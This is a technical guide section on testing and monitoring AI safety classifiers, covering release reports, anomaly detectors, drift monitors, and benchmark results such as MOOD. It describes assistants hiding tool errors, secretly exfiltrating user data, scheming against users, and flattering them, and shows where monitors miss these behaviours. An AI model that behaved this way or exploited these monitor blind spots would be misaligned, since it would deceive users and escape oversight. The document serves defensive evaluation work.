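Published weights need care because they may apply to error rates instead of error counts. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to each miss rate and 2 to the false positive rate on hard negatives. Under these weights, a rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate on ordinary prompts counts the same as a rise of ten points in a miss rate. In the invented service, those rises are 9,999 false alarms and 10 misses. One miss would therefore count as much as about 1,000 false alarms, even though the weight on the false positive rate is ten times the weight on a miss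 rate.

### Disputed labels

The developer should calculate the results three times, with disputed items counted as harmful, then counted as harmless, then left out. Suppose the classifier flags 90 of the 100 clearly harmful items in a slice, 8 of the 400 clearly harmless ones, and 8 of the 20 that annotators disagree about.

| Disputed items | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 2.0% |
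| Counted as harmful | 82% | 2.0% |
| Counted as harmless | 90% | 3.8% |

If the slice passes all three ways, the dispute doesn't affect the release. Otherwise, the person responsible for the policy should settle the labels without seeing the classifier's outputs.

Leaving out disputed items tends to make a classifier look better than it is, because they are often the hardest. Alfano and colleagues excluded segments that their labelling model could not settle, so their results describe only the clearer ones. A model's labels can also be wrong when nobody disputes them. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 replies that an automated judge had marked harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of usable harm.

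### A one-page release report

The developer should write down the pass marks before running the final test, basing them on what a flag triggers and how many flags the system can handle. For example, if reviewers can check 500 of the million requests that arrive each day, the false positive rate can be at most 0.05%.

A tested slice passes if its whole interval for recall is above the recall mark and its whole interval for false positives is below the false-positive mark. It fails if either interval is entirely on the wrong side of its mark. Otherwise it is undecided and needs more items. An untested slice gets no claim, even if similar slices passed.

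The example below is invented, for a service in which a flag sends the request to a slower second check.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier, version and threshold | Guard model 2.1, threshold 0.5 for all slices |
| Policy and version | Company policy, version 7 |
| Source of threshold | 5,000 harmless requests from last month's traffic, none used below |
| Pass marks | Recall at least 80%, false positive rate at most 2% |
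| Expected traffic | 50,000 requests a day, about 5 harmful |
| Disputed items | 31, left out; no decision changes if they count either way |
| Missing verdicts | 4, counted as not flagged |

| Slice | Harmful items flagged | Recall (95% interval) | Harmless items flagged | False positive rate (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 368 of 400 | 92% (89–94%) | 16 of 2,000 | 0.8% (0.5–1.3%) | Pass |
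| Swahili chat | 90 of 200 | 45% (38–52%) | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% (0.0–0.6%) | Fail: too many misses |
| Fiction | 85 of 100 | 85% (77–91%) | 6 of 500 | 1.2% (0.6–2.6%) | Undecided: test at least 250 harmful items and more harmless ones |
| Inputs over 100,000 tokens | 141 of 150 | 94% (89–97%) | 21 of 300 | 7.0% (4.6–10.5%) | Fail: too many false alarms |
| Burmese chat | Not tested | | Not tested | | No claim: not offered at launch |
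| Agent traces with new tools | Not tested | | Not tested | | No claim: a person approves each action |

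## Repairing gaps and detecting unfamiliar input in use

In the invented release report above, the classifier failed on Swahili chat and on very long inputs. A developer who knows about such a failure can collect examples and retrain. For kinds of text that nobody thought to test, the developer needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, or a change in traffic, after release.

### A few examples from real use

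Retraining for a known gap may take little data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. These conversations are not necessarily harmful, but detecting them raises the same problem of unfamiliar text. The probes were trained on data written by GPT-4o and tested on six datasets, which included medical notes, tool use and conversations about mental health. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model tested.

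The team then continued training the probes on a few examples from the test datasets' sources. Just 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUC. With more examples, the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest prompted judge. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples, since probes trained on both kinds beat probes trained only on real examples.

These probes did much better on new sources than the probes Wang and colleagues tested, probably because their training data was more varied. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o vary the subject, tone, length, language and style of the examples, and removed those that a word-counting classifier could label from a few words.

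The 32 examples came from the same sources as the test items, so the result applies only to gaps the developer already knows about. Finding the examples can also be hard. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 160,000 requests to contain 16 harmful ones. Most developers will have to ask people to write the harmful examples.

### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

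To measure how a guard model handles a kind of failure it wasn't trained on, researchers need to know what was in its training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* and left seven kinds of failure out of the training data. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

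The training set has about 85,000 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of chats released by Anthropic. A language model wrote replies with different levels of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful each one was. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 2,160 safe test conversations of the same kind, then measured recall. These are the results for a guard model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B:

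| Test set | What the assistant does | Conversations | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | Gives harmful replies like those in training | 784 | 90.8% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers harmful requests in disguised form | 583 | 46.3% |
| Tool deception, missing tools | Invents a tool or hides an error | 1,458 | 0.6% |
| Tool deception, hidden calls | Secretly uses a tool, for example to send out user data | 1,488 | 2.8% |
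| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 1,998 | 0.0% |
| Scheming | Plans in its reasoning to harm the user undetected | 1,006 | 37.1% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 | 49.9% |
| Controlling | Steers the user into harmful behaviour | 1,499 | 82.7% |

The paper gives an average recall of 38.8%, but that figure includes familiar harm. The average for the seven unfamiliar failures alone is 31.3%.

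In one of the missed conversations, a user asks for a gym playlist. The tool returns an error, but the assistant says it created the playlist. The wording is not offensive or dangerous. Larger guard models did no better on failures like this. Across six base models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, recall was at most 3.1% on both kinds of tool deception and zero on insecure code.

Six of the seven sets concern misconduct by the assistant, and only the jailbreaks involve a user seeking harmful help. MOOD is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary misuse in a new genre or language. The guard's training labels also followed a judge's definition of harmful replies, which may not have covered a false claim about a playlist. Some of the drop may come from MOOD's wider definition of harm rather than from unfamiliar text.

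To check that the seven failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for them. The model usually found matches in under 1% of conversations, but in 7.8% for controlling behaviour, the set with the highest recall. They attribute most of the matches to the model's mistakes.

### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

An anomaly detector scores how much a text differs from the training data, whether or not the text is harmful. Feng and colleagues combined their guard models with several anomaly detectors, two of which helped most.

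The first uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The team fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations, so that it learned to predict text of that kind. For each token in a new conversation, the model gives a probability *p* based on everything before it. The usual formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log pⱼ )

If the model gives every token a probability of 50%, perplexity is 2. If a flattering reply has so many unusual words that half of its tokens get only 10%, perplexity rises to 4.5. But if a lie about a tool makes just 5 tokens in 100 surprising, at 1% each, perplexity is only 2.4. Averaging dilutes the few surprising tokens, which is also why an averaging probe fails on long inputs. This fits the results, in which perplexity helped with sycophancy but not with tool deception.

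The second detector uses the guard model's own activations at the last token. The developer collects these for all the safe training conversations, then calculates their average *μ* and their covariance matrix *C*, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. For a new conversation with activations *x*,

Mahalanobis distance = √( (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) )

If the activations vary independently, this means dividing each one's distance from its average by its usual spread, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root of the total. Suppose two activations have spreads of 1 and 10. A text that is 3 from the first average and 10 from the second has a distance of √(3² + 1²), or 3.2. A text that is 0 and 20 away has a distance of √(0² + 2²), or 2. The first text is more unusual by this measure, even though the second is further from the average in straight-line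 distance.

The guard's score and the anomaly score are on different scales, so the team adds them with a weight:

combined score = guard score + λ · anomaly score

They use the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar harm at a 1% false positive rate. When they use both detectors, they put the two anomaly scores on a common scale and average them. They don't use any of the seven unfamiliar failures to choose λ, which keeps the test fair.

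### What the anomaly detectors caught and what they cost

The next table compares the guard model with three combinations. Its last column shows a guard with no anomaly detector, trained on the original data plus the other six kinds of failure.

| Share flagged | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both | Guard trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
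| Tool deception, missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Tool deception, hidden calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
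| Harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% | |

Adding both detectors raised average recall on the seven failures by 8 points. The paper's own average, which includes familiar harm, rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. The gain depends heavily on the threshold. The best combination adds only 2.3 points to the paper's average at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but 12.2 points at 2%. The gain also depends on the base model. On Gemma 2 27B, both detectors together raised average recall on the seven failures by only 0.4 points.

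In Feng and colleagues' tests, a small Qwen2.5 guard with anomaly detectors caught 29.9% of the unfamiliar failures, slightly more than the 28.5% caught by a guard 20 times larger without them. The paper stresses this result, but it didn't extend to Gemma 2, where the smallest model with both detectors caught 27.4% and the largest guard alone caught 32.9%.

The Swahili row shows that this method also flags harmless text when the language is unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. The same combination flagged only 1.8% of the English conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code. The 1% false positive rate therefore applies only to familiar text, and a service with many kinds of users would have a much higher rate.

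The guard alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations in MOOD, but none of them were harmful, so this doesn't show that it works in Swahili. A guard that ignored Swahili altogether, as OpenAI's moderation classifier ignores Burmese, would also have flagged none.

Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged. The new rate is still over seven times the rate for familiar text. The test conversations were all machine translations of one kind of English chat, so 20 examples may represent them better than they would represent real Swahili traffic. The developer also has to repeat the repair for every other kind of harmless text that the detector flags as unfamiliar.

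A different anomaly score caused fewer false alarms. The team prompted a general model to rate its certainty that a conversation was acceptable, then added the model's uncertainty to the guard's score. Recall on the seven failures rose by only 2.7 points, but the combined score flagged 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. Taking the highest score from five guard models didn't help, because the five nearly always agreed.

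### More varied training data

Feng and colleagues' results support a more favourable view of varied training data than their own conclusion, which is that it helps with some failures but not reliably. Training on the other six kinds of failure raised average recall on the missing one from 31.3% to 51.8%, a much larger gain than the anomaly detectors gave. The same was true for all six base models, with gains of 11 to 20 points. Fomin's remedies for held-out sources, which only reworked existing data, did not produce comparable gains.

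Some of the gain comes from similarity between the test sets. When Feng and colleagues added only hidden tool calls to the training data, recall on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. To account for this similarity, they trained separate guards, each with one extra kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the relevant six flagged it. A single guard trained on all six kinds did clearly better than this group on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%), but about the same or worse on most of the others.

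That comparison favours the group of six guards. Each may flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single guard may flag only 1%. Variety may therefore help more than the comparison suggests, but it didn't help with insecure code, where recall was still only 1.9%.

New data can also make a guard worse at something else. Adding insecure code to the training set reduced recall on scheming from 37.1% to 30.7%. After any retraining, the developer needs to rerun the tests on every slice, including those that passed before.

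### Trust the Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) go further in *Trust The Typical* by replacing the guard model with an anomaly detector. Their system, T3, trains only on safe text and treats anything unusual as potentially harmful. They report that one model trained on safe English text works in more than 14 languages, which seems to contradict the Swahili result.

T3 starts with a collection of safe prompts. Three embedding models turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Around each safe prompt, T3 draws a ball just large enough to contain its nearest neighbours in the collection. It draws similar balls around the incoming texts, using the other incoming texts as neighbours. It then calculates four things for each incoming text, as Ganguly and colleagues explain:

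1. Whether the text is inside any safe prompt's ball.
2. What share of the safe prompts' balls contain it.
3. What share of the safe prompts are inside the text's own ball.
4. Whether the nearest safe prompt is inside the text's own ball.

Using three embedding models gives 12 numbers per text. T3 learns which combinations of these numbers are normal for safe text and flags the rest. Performance levelled off at about 1,000 safe examples, so collecting enough should be easy.

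On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 14 languages, one version of T3 had an AUC between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language. But the test compared harmful text in each language with safe prompts from OpenAssistant, a separate public collection. A detector that had learned to recognise OpenAssistant prompts and flag everything else would also score close to 1. MOOD's Swahili set provides the missing control because it tests harmless text in an unfamiliar language. OpenAssistant is itself multilingual, so the safe data may not have been purely English.

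T3 may still handle multiple languages better than MOOD's detector. Its embedding models include one the team chose for its multilingual abilities, and such models give translations of a sentence similar embeddings. MOOD's detector uses the activations of a guard fine-tuned on one kind of English chat. A fair comparison would test both on harmful and harmless texts from the same source in each language.

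The same issue affects T3's tests in professional fields. It had an AUC above 0.99 on harmful requests about code, but the safe prompts were again general ones, so harmless code could look just as strange. When safe and harmful text came from the same source, T3 did less well:

- **OR-Bench**, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, with some toxic ones for comparison. After training on 3,500 of the harmless prompts, T3 had an AUC of up to 0.934. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the toxic prompts, it flagged at least 22% of the harmless ones, compared with 15% for a small Llama Guard model.
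- **HH-RLHF**, where T3 had to separate the replies that people preferred from those they rejected. Its AUC was about 0.5, the same as guessing, and so was that of every other method tested. The two replies can differ by a single word, and some of the preferred ones contain profanity.

Another limitation is that T3's third and fourth measures depend on the other texts in the test batch. Without these two measures, the share of safe prompts flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful ones rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. In a benchmark, a harmful text has many similar texts around it, so its ball is small and contains few safe prompts. Harm is rare in live traffic, so a harmful text's nearest neighbours there would mostly be harmless, and the higher figures are probably a better guide to how T3 would perform.

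### Noticing changes in traffic

An anomaly detector looks at one text at a time. A developer can also watch whether the classifier's scores change as a group, which requires no labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The monitor stores 100 or 200 scores from normal traffic and compares them with the same number of recent scores:

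D = the largest value, over all scores s, of | share of recent scores up to s − share of stored scores up to s |

If 95% of the stored scores are 0.2 or lower but only 70% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a level that harmless traffic rarely reaches.

Leong ran the monitor 800 times, across four classifiers and five kinds of changed text. Every run produced an alarm. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm came after the change and a parallel stream without the change produced none. With 100 scores, the average delay was 40 texts. The delay was longest, at 94 texts, for Llama Guard 3 on prompts in Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore.

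These conditions made the change easy to detect, because the new texts replaced all the old traffic at once and were mostly harmful. The stored scores came from harmless prompts, so the monitor was partly reacting to a sudden rise in harm. In a simulation where the new text made up part of the traffic, its share had to reach 20% before the monitor detected it at least 80% of the time. A new language with 1% of the traffic would probably go unnoticed. Running a separate monitor for each slice would help, because the new text would be a larger share of a slice's traffic than of the total.

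Varied but harmless prompts can also trigger false alarms. One classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mix of harmless prompts from five sources, then fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the alarm threshold using a representative mix. Creative writing prompts were the main cause. The classifier had scored 62% of them as unsafe, and even after Leong removed those, the remaining creative prompts still had unusual scores.

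Monitoring a classifier's scores cannot detect unfamiliar harmful text that receives the same scores as harmless text. Comparing the classifier's internal activations can reveal a change in the input that doesn't affect the scores. In Leong's tests, this comparison detected all 120 changed streams within the first 100 new texts, with false alarms on 0% to 10% of unchanged samples, depending on the classifier.

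After an alarm, the developer may want to recalibrate without waiting for new labels. Leong tried this with conformal prediction, which uses old labelled examples to decide whether a classifier should give a verdict or abstain. The method keeps every plausible label and is meant to include the true one 90% of the time. To adapt to new traffic, it gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new texts.

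On reworded prompts, the share of cases that included the true label fell from 91% to 40% for a small classifier called DeBERTa, and reweighting raised it to 79%. For Llama Guard 3, the share fell from 89% to 18%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. Reweighting failed in much the same way, and without warning, for three of the four classifiers. It could tell old and new texts apart perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight, which changed nothing.

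Compressing each text's activations to 32 numbers fixed the problem for Llama Guard 3 on one kind of change, published jailbreaks, where it raised the share from 56% to 89%. But all the old labelled examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the test doesn't show how the method would work on ordinary traffic. For now, labelling a fresh sample and resetting the threshold is much safer than automatic recalibration.

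### Updates to the model beneath a probe

Even if the traffic stays the same, an update to the main model can change the activations that a probe reads.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates for a simple toxicity classifier. They trained it on the activations of small Qwen models, then added noise to the activations of the test comments without retraining the classifier. AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, the same as guessing. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, so a dashboard showing it would have looked almost normal. The classifier made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 80%.

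It is unknown how often a real update does this, because random noise may not resemble the effects of retraining a model. The noise was also probably larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe the damaging level as a shift of about one degree, but noise of 0.02 in each of 896 activations adds up to about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6 of the original vector's length, which would turn the vector by about 30 degrees. The experiment shows that a broken probe can remain confident, but it doesn't show that tiny updates break probes.

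The advice to retrain the classifier with every model update is sensible anyway. Before replacing the old version, the developer should run both versions on the same labelled test set and compare recall and the false positive rate for each slice. The classifier's confidence and overall flag rate can't replace those labels.

A separate guard model doesn't break in this way when the main model changes, though it may have to classify replies in a new style. Prompted judges have a different weakness, which is that they can fail to return a score. Leong found that three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts when limited to 16 tokens, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. The monitoring software then replaced each empty answer with a default score. A developer who swaps an ordinary judge for a reasoning model should first check how often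 it gives no verdict.

### Choosing what to do about a gap

A developer who finds a kind of text on which the classifier fails can retrain it, add a second stage, send cases to human reviewers or restrict its use. The choice depends on how bad a miss would be, what data is available and how much of that text the classifier receives.

1. **Restrict first if a miss could cause severe or irreversible harm.** The developer can withhold a language, limit input length or turn off a tool until the slice passes.
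2. **Retrain if the developer can get enough examples.** A few dozen may be enough for a probe, but proving that the repair worked takes many more, as the sample sizes in the previous section show. If the classifier already ranks the slice well, a new threshold may be enough.
3. **Add a second stage if another classifier already passes on the slice.** To fix false alarms, the second classifier needs to see only the flagged items. To fix misses, it has to see the whole slice, including items that the first classifier confidently passes.
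4. **Send cases to people if the volume is small and the decision can wait.** To fix misses, they too have to see the whole slice and not just the flags.
5. **Keep the restriction if none of these works.**

The error-predicting models in *CorrectGuard* could also serve as a second stage. Two of the three methods improved accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets missing from their training. More accurate guards generally benefited less, so a second stage seems most useful for a weak guard that the developer can't retrain.

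Applied to four slices in the invented release report, the rule gives:

| Slice | Problem | Until it is fixed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili chat | Recall of 45%, or 75% with a lower threshold, against a mark of 80% | Send all Swahili chat to a multilingual judge that passes | Retrain on prompts by native speakers |
| Inputs over 100,000 tokens | 7% false positives | Let the existing second check handle the extra flags, if there is capacity | Retrain with harmless long inputs |
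| Burmese chat | Not tested | Keep it unavailable | Build a test with native speakers |
| Agent traces with new tools | Not tested | Have a person approve each action | Test with new tools held out |

An anomaly detector flags unfamiliar input, which the classifier may still handle correctly, so a flag alone shouldn't block a user. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, and 2% are harmless but of a kind the detector has never seen. If it flags 98.4% of those and 1% of the rest, it produces about 29,500 flags a day, far too many for people to read. The developer can group the flags by language, genre or tool and have people label perhaps 100 from each group. If a group is harmless, the developer adds examples from it to the detector's reference data. If the classifier makes many mistakes on a group, the developer makes it a new slice with its own test.

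People should also label a random sample of traffic that nothing flagged, because MOOD's detectors missed over 90% of the tool deception and nearly all of the insecure code. If one unflagged conversation in 1,000 has such a problem, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.
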